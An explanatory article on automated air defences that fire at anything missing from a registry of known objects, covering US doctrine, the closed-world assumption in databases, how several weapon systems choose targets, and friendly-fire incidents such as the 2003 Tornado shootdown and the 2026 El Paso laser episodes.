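# Automated defence systems that fire at any object missing from their registry

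## What does it mean to fire at anything that is not on the list?

Some automated defences pick their targets by elimination. They compare each object their sensors detect with a list of objects known to be harmless, such as friendly aircraft or working satellites, and treat anything not on the list as a target. How much people should trust such a list matters for air and missile defence, anti-drone weapons, lasers aimed at objects in orbit, and sentry guns.

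Suppose a radar beside an airfield picks up a small object twelve kilometres out, heading for the runway. The defence system's computer combines the radar returns into a *track*, a running estimate of the object's position and movement. It sends an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder would answer with a code, and gets no answer. It then searches the day's flight plans for one that fits the track and finds none. If it is set to fire at anything unmatched, it now fires. At that point the system has a rough estimate of where the object is going and two checks that found no match, but no evidence of what the object is.

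A *registry* is any record of known objects that a defence consults, such as flight plans or transponder codes. The instruction in the example, to treat any object missing from the registry as a target, is the *registry rule*. An object is *unlisted* when the system has not matched it to an entry, even if an entry exists. An aircraft with a valid flight plan is therefore unlisted if the software fails to connect the plan with the track.

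A system that fires at anything missing from its registry treats an object as a target unless someone has established that it is harmless. The opposite rule is to fire only at objects shown to be hostile, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to shoot. Under both rules, the system spares a registered friend and fires at an enemy it has recognised. It fires at everything else in the sky only under the registry rule.

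The two rules therefore tend to produce different mistakes. A *false positive* is a harmless object treated as a threat, and a *false negative* is a real threat treated as harmless. Under the registry rule, any harmless aircraft missing from the list becomes a false positive if it flies within range, while false negatives come mainly from enemies that manage to match an entry. The opposite rule mainly produces false negatives, because gaps in what the defence knows about its enemies let real attackers through.

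Faults also affect the two rules differently. If the link to the flight-plan computer drops, a system under the registry rule finds no match for any object, and its targets grow to include everything that its other checks do not clear. If a system that fires only at proven enemies loses its library of enemy signatures, it has fewer targets. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* when a fault leaves the system in the state that does least harm, but it isn't obvious which state that is for a weapon meant to stop incoming missiles.

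### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air defence crews already work under both rules, depending on their commanders' orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which is US doctrine for all the armed services, sets out three such orders. Under *weapons free*, the least restrictive, units may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, which the doctrine describes as the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

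The table gives the resulting permissions but leaves out one exception. Under weapons free and weapons tight, a unit may normally engage a missile that directly threatens it, whoever launched the missile.

| Label on the track | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | Do not fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Unknown | May fire | Do not fire | Only in self-defence or on a specific order |
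| Hostile | May fire | May fire | Only in self-defence or on a specific order |

The orders differ most in the middle row, where weapons free is the registry rule. A National Academies glossary restates the three orders for systems that shoot down small drones, and there too weapons free allows firing at any drone that nobody has positively recognised as friendly.

As a human order, though, weapons free has limits that a rule written into software may lack. An area air defence commander, or an authorised subordinate, declares it for a particular area and time. Other blocks of airspace, and other types of weapon in the same airspace, can be under a stricter order at the same time. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US forces generally pass the current status by voice and text chat rather than over the data links that connect their weapon systems, which suggests that a person has to act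 on each change. The order also says only that units *may* engage, so a crew can still hesitate, look again, or call the control tower, whereas a machine with the same wording as its firing condition must fire whenever that condition is met.

US doctrine has a version that applies to a particular place, the weapons free zone. Commanders may set one up around key government infrastructure while the surrounding areas stay at weapons tight or weapons hold. The formal definition excludes air bases, such as the airfield in the example above. The definition doesn't include a reason, but a likely one is that friendly aircraft converge on air bases. Air bases can have a more forgiving arrangement, the base defence zone. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes it as a volume of air no larger than the reach of the base's short-range weapons, with its own procedures for entry,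 exit and IFF.

Read literally, weapons free covers neutral aircraft, since they are not friendly. A proviso protects them by requiring any engagement to follow the current rules of engagement, the directives that limit when US forces may fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to keep those rules consistent with the international air corridors, which civilian aircraft, even an adversary's, may use until the responsible authority closes them.

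### The closed-world assumption

Computer scientists call the step from "no entry" to "no such thing" the *closed-world assumption*. Reiter (1977) used this name in *On Closed World Data Bases* and illustrated it with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If a clerk finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the clerk concludes that the flight does not connect them. Nobody has recorded that fact, so the clerk infers it from the missing entry, assuming that the database is complete.

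In formal terms, *P(c)* is the claim that object *c* has property *P*. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats *P(c)* as false whenever it cannot prove *P(c)* from its database. Under the *open-world assumption*, it leaves *P(c)* unknown. Reiter shows the difference with four teachers, *a* to *d*, and a table of whom they teach. The table shows *a* and *b* teaching student B and has no such entry for *c* or *d*. If asked who does not teach B, a closed-world system returns *c* and *d*, while an open-world system can name nobody, because a missing row does not prove that a teacher doesn't teach B.

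There are good practical reasons to prefer the second behaviour, since false statements vastly outnumber true ones and no airline could list every route it does not fly. The assumption is also very common. In a review of Reiter's paper *On Closed World Data Bases*, published under the same title, Imielinski (1999) recalled Reiter's observation that queries in SQL, the standard database language, make this assumption. A programmer who writes a query for tracks with no matching flight plan therefore makes it too, without having to state it.

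The drawback of the closed-world assumption is that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", in Reiter's words. A defence system that applies it can prove from the registry that the listed aircraft are friendly, and it concludes that every other aircraft is not friendly, which leaves no category for unknown aircraft. Reiter proved that under this assumption every answer is definite, so none takes the form "either this one or that one".

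The closed-world assumption sometimes produces a contradiction. Suppose two tracks cross, and the controller knows that one of them is a returning patrol aircraft but can no longer tell which. The database contains "A is friendly or B is friendly", but neither half follows from it. The closed-world assumption then marks both as not friendly, although the controller knows that one of them is. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements each make at most one positive claim. A bare list of friendly aircraft is such a database, so applying the assumption to it never produces a contradiction. But a consistent list can still be incomplete. If a friendly aircraft is missing, the system wrongly concludes that it is not friendly, and no contradiction reveals the error.

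[Correction: in the last sentence above, delete the words "I would be no help if it did not, since", which are a drafting slip. It should begin "Consistency is a much weaker property than completeness".]

Reasoning from an absence is sound when the list is complete. The Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of a bus schedule, which does not list the times when no bus leaves, though passengers rightly infer them. Philosophers state the condition as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true", in the wording of *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*. For a defence system, this means that if the object were friendly, the registry would list it and the system would have found the entry. A bus company can meet the condition because it both runs the buses and writes the timetable, but an air defence unit does not run most of the traffic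 that passes its radar.

Even a complete list of friends would only establish that an unlisted object is not a friend. Concluding that the object is dangerous requires the further assumption that everything that is not a friend is an enemy, which is contrary to air defence practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have operators sort tracks into friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown, and an object that nobody has identified as friendly may need further assessment. The radio code words that the U.S. Marine Corps (2025) shares with the other services include "stranger", for unidentified traffic that is taking no part in the action, and "suspect", for a track that is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality. A missing entry is a fact about the list rather than about any of these properties of the object.

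A commander can rationally order weapons free without believing that unlisted objects are hostile. When many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, the commander may accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to reduce the chance that one attacker gets through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this trade-off and leave the decision to the commander. The order can be a good decision even when most unlisted objects are harmless, because letting one attacker through could do more harm than firing on them. But it is a reasoning error for the software to then label an unlisted object hostile, since the commander only decided not to wait for better identification.

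Commanders can also make it safer to assume that an unlisted object is hostile by restricting air traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration prohibits flight in certain airspace over the US Navy's ballistic missile submarine bases at Kings Bay and Bangor, which reduces low overflights and makes potentially hostile aircraft easier to pick out. Because little legitimate traffic remains, an unexpected aircraft is stronger evidence of a threat there than it would be over a city. Even so, according to the U.S. Air Force, an incursion alerts the security force, which then chooses among planned or immediate responses.

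### What systems use besides the list

Real systems usually consider an object's speed, course and other behaviour as well as the list. US doctrine distinguishes *positive identification*, which relies on evidence from the object itself, such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report, from *procedural identification*, which depends on whether the object keeps to prescribed routes, altitudes and times. An aircraft that follows these rules counts as friendly, while one that breaks them may count as hostile if nothing else positively identifies it.

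A system that also considers behaviour may still apply a form of the registry rule. Procedural identification uses a list of permitted ways to fly, and an aircraft that departs from them can lose its presumption of innocence, much as one without a flight plan does. A related method gives one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "guilt by association" and warn that it can expose friendly aircraft to fire and protect enemy ones.

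Whether such evidence protects an aircraft can depend on the exact wording of the order. In the 2017 doctrine, weapons free permits fire at any target not *positively* identified as friendly. Read strictly, that includes an aircraft whose only evidence of being friendly is that it flew the right corridor. The U.S. Marine Corps' 2025 code words drop "positively" from weapons free and add it to weapons tight, which permits fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under the 2025 wording of weapons free, the aircraft in the corridor would be spared. The code list is shorthand for use on the radio, and the change may just be loose drafting, but a programmer would have to pick one version.

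Identification and the decision to fire are also separate steps. In the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), operators label a track and pass it on before evaluating the threat and assigning a weapon. The same doctrine urges "great caution" with autonomous identification. Current US policy on drones over domestic bases is even further from a rule of firing at anything unlisted. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on a memorandum of 8 December 2025, refers commanders to the "totality of circumstances" and explains that the department deliberately left the criteria for engagement loose. A drone's absence from a list can be one of those circumstances, but the policy does not make it decisive.

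How much the decision to fire depends on the list varies greatly with the object. A ballistic missile's path is strong evidence by itself, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that the rules should normally allow crews to engage one as soon as they detect it. This matters most for *point defence*, a short-range system that protects one ship, base or vehicle and leaves little time to check anything. A light aircraft's speed and course are much weaker evidence, and authority to fire on aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher. Small drones' flight paths can be as ambiguous as a light aircraft's, yet in the doctrine's example the lowest-level short-range units have authority to shoot them down, as they do with cruise missiles.

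## How does an automatic defence system decide what to fire at?

Most automatic air defences follow roughly the same steps. They detect an object, build a track, compare the track with whatever registry they have, classify the object by how it moves, rank it against other threats, fire, and check the result. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, traces the operating principle back to the Mark 56, an American system of the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved greatly since then, but the principle has hardly changed, and by 2017 at least 89 countries had systems that use it.

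Some weapons skip the registry check, including Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as the last line of defence on many warships. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as the functions Phalanx performs by itself, but does not list checking whether the object is a friend.

### From an echo to a track

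A radar has to filter out most of what it receives. Waves, rain and coastline return echoes that can be orders of magnitude stronger than a small missile's. To pick out the missile, the radar uses the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that an object causes when it moves towards or away from the receiver. The processor treats echoes with little or no shift as clutter and removes them.

This filter can both miss real targets and raise false alarms. Rzemien and Roulette's *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory recorded the gun's raw radar signals in the 1980s and 1990s, partly to find out why it raised so many false alarms. One likely cause was "sea spikes", strong echoes that last several seconds and may come from breaking waves. Other false alarms appeared near large land masses, whose echoes overloaded the receiver.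 On one ship with two Phalanx mounts, false detections rose when both radars were transmitting, except on a day when the sea was almost flat. The laboratory found that pulses from one radar were disturbing the other, and proposed a small change in the pulses' timing, which the Navy then tested successfully on other ships.

The clutter filter usually discards an object that fits nothing at this stage. A hovering helicopter's body has no speed relative to the ship, so the filter discards its echo along with those of the waves, and the radar detects the helicopter only because its spinning blades shift the signal. The system checks only the remaining objects against the registry, so it fires at an unlisted object only if that object has passed the filter.

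The computer predicts where each existing track should be at the next sweep of the radar, and attaches any new echo that falls close enough to the prediction. An echo that fits no prediction starts a tentative track, which the computer drops if the following sweeps add nothing to it. Waiting for those sweeps takes a little time, but one echo is not enough to confirm a track. This method can endanger a friendly aircraft that fades from the radar for a moment, because it may come back as a new track without the friendly label that an operator gave the old one.

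### Matching, classifying and ranking

Once the system has a track, it can compare the track with the registry, as in the airfield example. An object that matches nothing normally goes on to the next step as an unknown. But under the pure registry rule, the remaining steps only determine when the system fires at it.

According to SIPRI, air defences generally identify incoming threats by their trajectory and velocity. This is often enough to identify a sea-skimming missile, since hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship at 300 metres per second just above the waves. But a light aircraft and a slow attack drone can have similar trajectories and speeds, which makes them hard to tell apart this way.

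If the programmers gave the classifier a class for unknowns, an unfamiliar track can stay there while the system gathers more data. Otherwise, the classifier assigns it to the class it resembles most, and the system applies that class's rules.

A system can rank targets without knowing what they are. A simple measure is the time to arrival, *t* = *d*/*v*, where *d* is the object's distance and *v* is the speed at which it is closing. An unidentified object 12 km away that closes at 60 m/s will arrive in 200 seconds. A missile 15 km away that closes at 300 m/s will arrive in 50 seconds, so it ranks first even though it is farther away. An unlisted object that moves slowly therefore ranks low, but under the registry rule the system will still fire at it once the more urgent targets are gone.

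### Firing and checking the result

Whether the weapon then fires depends on its mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, which did not fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, its captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said there had been no time to switch modes. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said the gun should still have sounded an alarm in manual, and investigators suspected that it was not in full working order. Even with a fully working gun, manual mode reduces the risk of firing at a harmless aircraft but increases the risk of failing to fire at a real threat.

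After firing, the system has to determine whether the target is still dangerous. Wreckage is difficult to assess because it appears in no registry and may still be moving towards the defended ship. In October 1989, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone during an exercise off the US East Coast, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds from the gun struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

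### How many seconds there are

The usual argument for letting a machine go through these steps alone is that people are too slow. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such weapons as built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. The argument is stronger for faster objects. The table assumes that the radar first detects the object at 15 km and that the object flies straight in at constant speed. The last column gives the time from detection until the object is 2 km away, roughly where Phalanx opens fire.

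| Closing speed | Arrives after | Is 2 km away after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m/s (a light aircraft) | 300 s | 260 s |
| 300 m/s (a fast jet or subsonic missile) | 50 s | 43 s |
| 850 m/s (a supersonic missile) | 18 s | 15 s |

The system's reaction takes up part of this. SIPRI gives 6 seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, then Britain's main air defence missile. An object moving at 850 m/s covers 5.1 km in that time, a third of the whole distance. On its most sensitive setting, Phalanx can fire two seconds after detecting a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). But it has to wait for the target to come within range, and the supersonic missile crosses the last 2 km in 2.4 seconds.

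The system can complete an IFF query and a database search in even the shortest of these times, but a person needs longer to find out why the search failed. In 50 seconds a crew can make one radio call and perhaps hear an answer, but in 18 seconds they probably can't do even that.

With a light aircraft they have five minutes. Time pressure is therefore greatest for fast objects, whose speed is already good evidence of what they are. There is usually time to check slow objects, for which the system would have to rely more on the missing registry entry. The exception is a slow object that the radar detects late, such as a small drone that appears from behind a building.

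### Four designs compared

Phalanx, Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome all automate the decision, but they base it on different things.

| System | What mainly decides | Role of a registry | What happens to an unlisted object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx | Whether the object's movement could bring it onto the ship | None of its own | The same as to a listed one |
| Patriot | The class that the software gives the track | IFF is one input | Depends on its class and the firing mode |
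| Aegis | Rules that the crew sets in advance | As large as the crew makes it | Whatever the active rules provide |
| Iron Dome | Where the object will land | Small | Spared if it will fall on empty ground |

**Phalanx** has no IFF of its own. Its computer tests whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. An enemy aircraft that is flying away fails the first test, so the gun does not fire at it. A friendly jet that passes all the tests is a valid target. Phalanx therefore treats anything that moves like a threat the way a system following the registry rule would if its registry were empty.

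The ship's other defences reduce this risk, because Phalanx is only the innermost layer. The 1991 Los Angeles Times diagram *Shielding U.S. Warships* shows a ship's missiles engaging at 40 to 60 miles, its larger guns at 8 to 13, its decoys and jamming inside 2, and Phalanx at about 1. The crew therefore has several chances to identify an object before it gets that close. But the objects that get through include both enemies the outer layers missed and friends the crew deliberately spared. Phalanx cannot tell them apart by itself, so the crew has to do so by choosing when to put the gun in automatic.

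The designers also limited what the land version may shoot at. SIPRI notes that Centurion, which protects bases, engages only incoming projectiles in the air, while the naval gun can also fire at fast boats. This seems to be because a wrongful engagement is more likely on land.

**Patriot**, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, relies much more on classification. According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), the army first intended it for use against aircraft but has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the 1991 Gulf War. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. Hawley writes that over 25 years, crews gradually moved from controlling the system by hand to supervising its automation.

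Patriot's classification of a target matters because crews are normally allowed to fire at a ballistic missile as soon as it is detected. If the system labels an aircraft as a missile, crews may fire at it under the same rule. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft that had been labelled as missiles. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify tracks.

**Aegis**, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, leaves more to the crew. Before a threat appears, the crew enters conditions such as a track's speed, height, distance, direction and IFF status, and decides what the system should do when a track meets them. One rule might alert an operator, and another might make the system fire automatically. A captain far out at sea in wartime could activate a broad rule and switch to a narrow one near an airport.

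An Aegis crew can choose to write a registry rule. A rule to fire at every approaching track that gives no friendly IFF reply would be close to a pure registry rule. Adding a minimum speed of, say, 250 m/s would exclude light aircraft and most helicopters, whether or not they replied. The quality of the decision depends on whether the crew foresaw the situation, because the system applies the rule as written even to objects that nobody considered. People can also make many mistakes when using a system with rules. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after what Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes as a rapid series of missteps.

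Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, instead decides whether to fire by predicting where a rocket will land. Its computer makes the prediction after radar has tracked the rocket for part of its flight. If the rocket is heading for empty ground, the system doesn't fire, which also saves an interceptor for a more dangerous rocket.

The prediction works because a rocket whose motor has burnt out follows a path set by gravity and air resistance. Without air resistance, a rocket at the top of its arc, at height *h* and moving sideways at speed *v*, would land after *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, at a horizontal distance of *vt*. At a height of 3,000 metres and a speed of 300 m/s, with *g* at 9.8 m/s², it would land about 7.4 km away after about 25 seconds. An error of 5 m/s in the measured speed would shift the predicted landing point by about 120 metres. That is tolerable when the nearest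 houses are 2 km away, but the system would need a safety margin at the edge of a town.

This design is the furthest of the four from the registry rule. It can hold fire without identifying an object's owner, because the harm depends on where the object lands. But it works only on objects that cannot change course. A drone or an aircraft can turn, so its current path doesn't reliably predict where it will land, and the system has to use some other test.

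### Two accidents with Phalanx

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away from a ship. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, was in automatic engagement mode and fired a quick burst at the chaff. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, an official US account, cites an estimate by Missouri's former executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. Most bounced off, but one went through a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

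Accounts differ on what set off the burst. GulfLINK states that the gun malfunctioned during the engagement in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later that afternoon, during a false alarm. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile, Missouri released chaff, and Jarrett's gun, already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff.

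In the second account, the gun could have been working properly and free to fire at whatever passed its tests. But a drifting chaff cloud should fail a minimum-speed test, which may be why the official account mentions a malfunction. An IFF check would not have helped in either case, because chaff cannot answer a query and the gun was not aiming at Missouri, which was merely in the line of fire. To prevent this accident, the system would have needed to use a registry to locate friendly ships and hold fire in their direction, rather than to label the target.

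The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at, and Yugiri's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Early suspicion fell on a mechanical fault. The Virginian-Pilot reported that, according to Japanese defence officials, the gun's programming should have made it impossible to hit the plane.

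Japanese investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and they faulted the captain for missing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The finding suggests that this gun, unlike Jarrett's, needed a person's order to fire.

A weapon that identifies targets by their movement has difficulty telling a towed target from the aircraft pulling it, because the two have the same speed and course and differ only in position. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, about 175 m/s, and reports two lengths for the cable. US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, whereas a Japanese official put it at 100 metres. At the longer distance, the target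 would have passed any given point some 23 seconds after the jet, which is plenty of time to let the aircraft go by, so the officer's order looks like a much worse mistake if the cable was long. At 100 metres, the gap would have been 0.6 seconds.

The aircraft was there by arrangement and everyone on board Yugiri knew it was friendly, but that information never reached the gun in a form that could stop it from firing. No registry entry was missing. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras aligned with the barrel, which The War Zone notes allow operators to identify a target by sight.

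### Drones that broadcast who they are

A registry has become more practical for small aircraft because many drones now broadcast their identity. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule, most drones in the United States must broadcast an identifier, their position, height and speed, and the location of the operator or the take-off point. They send this about once a second over radio links such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal.

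A counter-drone system can check a drone's broadcast identifier against a list of permitted drones, such as the serial numbers of a base's own inspection drones. The software first pairs the broadcast with an object on the radar by checking that their positions agree, then looks up the identifier. If either step fails, the system treats the drone as unlisted. Pairing is difficult when drones fly close together. At 15 m/s a drone moves 15 metres between broadcasts, so the software could easily swap the labels of two drones 10 metres apart.

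A missing broadcast is only weak evidence of hostility, because the rule exempts recreational drones under 250 grams and lets hobbyists fly without broadcast equipment at approved sites. A broadcast also doesn't prove that a drone is harmless. The rule doesn't require messages to include proof of who sent them, so an attacker can record a permitted drone's identifier and transmit it. Sparing every drone with a listed identifier would therefore protect that attacker, and firing at every silent drone would hit exempt recreational drones.

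Remote ID may be more useful for finding the pilot. A drone first seen at 2 km and flying at 15 m/s takes about 130 seconds to arrive, and if its broadcast gives the operator's location, a guard can set off towards the operator at once. Inside the United States, defenders may also need to contact local, state and federal agencies. The U.S. Air Force's 2025 advice on defending air bases warns that this coordination can delay a response if commanders have not planned for it. Agreeing on a list of permitted drones with those agencies beforehand removes the need for some of the calls.

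## Why would a harmless object be missing from the list?

A harmless object can be missing from the list for at least five reasons. Nobody lists some things, such as toy balloons. One agency may know about an aircraft without telling the agency that has the weapon. A friendly aircraft may give no answer because its transponder has failed. Data that would clear an aircraft may exist but never reach the operators. Or nobody may check an available record before firing. Each of these faults has led someone to fire at a harmless object since 2001.

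The cases below show where an automated system's registry would fail, because the system would depend on the same transponders, flight plans and data links. None of them is a pure example of the registry rule, though. In most, people decided to fire, and they had other grounds for suspicion besides the missing entry.

### Things that nobody lists

On the night of 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. According to an anonymous US official in Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), the Pentagon had allowed US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to use a high-energy laser against a suspected drug cartel drone. The official said that CBP had shot the object down and that it now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon.

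Other accounts disagree with parts of this. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the closure on a cartel drone and announced that the threat was over, while Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said members of Congress had heard something different. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser did not hit a target. According to Flying's *Anti-Drone Laser Test Prompted El Paso Airspace Closure*, CBP aimed at several suspected drones, one of which was a balloon, and reportedly disabled at least one real cartel drone. If so, Duffy and the anonymous official may have been describing different shots. Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work—and why flights stopped over El Paso* reported that Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees aviation, called the details "unclear". Several outlets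 reported that the operators chose the balloon as a target, which matters more here than whether the beam hit it.

A party balloon has no transponder, serial number or flight plan, and the person who releases it doesn't report it to anyone. Mylar balloons also tend to have a thin metal coating that reflects radar, so one may look more substantial on a screen than it is. Birds and kites aren't in any registry either. The catalogue of satellites in orbit is also incomplete.

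The operators had reason to guess that a small unidentified object near El Paso was a drone. Officials told Congress that in the last six months of 2024 they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border, or about 150 a day. But the missing registry entry gave the operators almost no further reason to think so, because a balloon and a smuggler's drone are equally unlikely to have one. Only evidence from the object itself can distinguish them. A balloon drifts with the wind, while a drone can hover in a breeze or fly against it, and a camera may show which it is.

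### One agency's drone and another agency's laser

About two weeks later, the US military used a laser to shoot down one of CBP's own drones, members of Congress said on 26 February. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) described a case of mistaken identity. The FAA then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. In a joint statement, the FAA, CBP and the Pentagon said that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from commercial flights and populated areas.

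Listing this drone would have been easy, because the federal agency that owned it could have supplied its serial number and planned route. The people operating the laser evidently did not know whose it was, and they could not tell a drone on somebody else's list from an unlisted one.

The drone's location probably also made it look like a threat. An unexpected aircraft is more suspicious in restricted airspace, such as that over the US Navy's submarine bases. That inference works only if the defenders know about everyone who has a good reason to be there. If a second agency flies in the area without their knowledge, the restriction makes its aircraft look more threatening than they would over open country.

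Three senior Democrats on House committees blamed the administration for sidestepping a bipartisan bill that would have trained drone operators and improved communication between the Pentagon, the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP. The military already must formally notify the FAA whenever it takes counter-drone action in US airspace. This notice mainly helps keep airliners away from the beam. It would save another agency's drone only if it went out before the shot and reached someone who knew the drone was there.

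Most of the coordination since then has also been about airliners. In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). By early September a military laser in the Rio Grande Valley had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks (CBS News, 2026, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*). Officials said they coordinated regularly with the FAA to protect civilians. The 75% drop in drone flights there suggests that many of the drones belonged to smugglers or their scouts, although the owner of a harmless drone would also have reason to stay away.

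In November 2026 five federal departments, including those responsible for the military, the border and air traffic, signed an agreement on counter-drone operations. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, links the agreement to a recent surge in unauthorised drone flights over sensitive sites. According to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026), it sets up a joint process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone technology without interfering with aircraft or their navigation equipment. The agencies could also use this process to tell each other where their own drones are flying, which they needed to do in February.

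### A friendly aircraft that gives no answer

An aircraft can also drop off the list in flight, when its transponder fails. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet as it descended, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists the Tornado's failure to reply as only one of eight contributory factors.

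The inquiry board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and that the crew did not know. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it because they believed theirs was working.

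The battery had an IFF problem as well, because it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft also used. The board thought this had made the accident more likely. But if the Tornado's transponder had lost power completely, it could not have replied in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have made no difference.

Patriot's software also used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile, along with the object's flight profile. The crew may have taken the missing reply as confirmation of the missile label, even though the label was already partly based on it, so one broken transponder could count as evidence twice. According to the board, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

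To be classified as a missile, a silent track also had to move like one. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the army should have used much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

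The crew had few other ways to discover the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board believed that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed.

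British and American officials explained the misidentification differently. US Central Command attributed it to the failed IFF transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed the existing rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause and named the broad missile criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the IFF. The British account seems more useful for preventing a repeat, because transponders will sometimes fail in a large air campaign, and a defence that needs every one of them to work will eventually fire at a friendly aircraft.

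The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. Both changes would let the crew know that they had become unlisted in time to do something about it.

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriots killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew his F/A-18C back towards his carrier. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home. He also described the "airborne highways" meant to keep more than 1,000 aircraft a day from colliding over Iraq.

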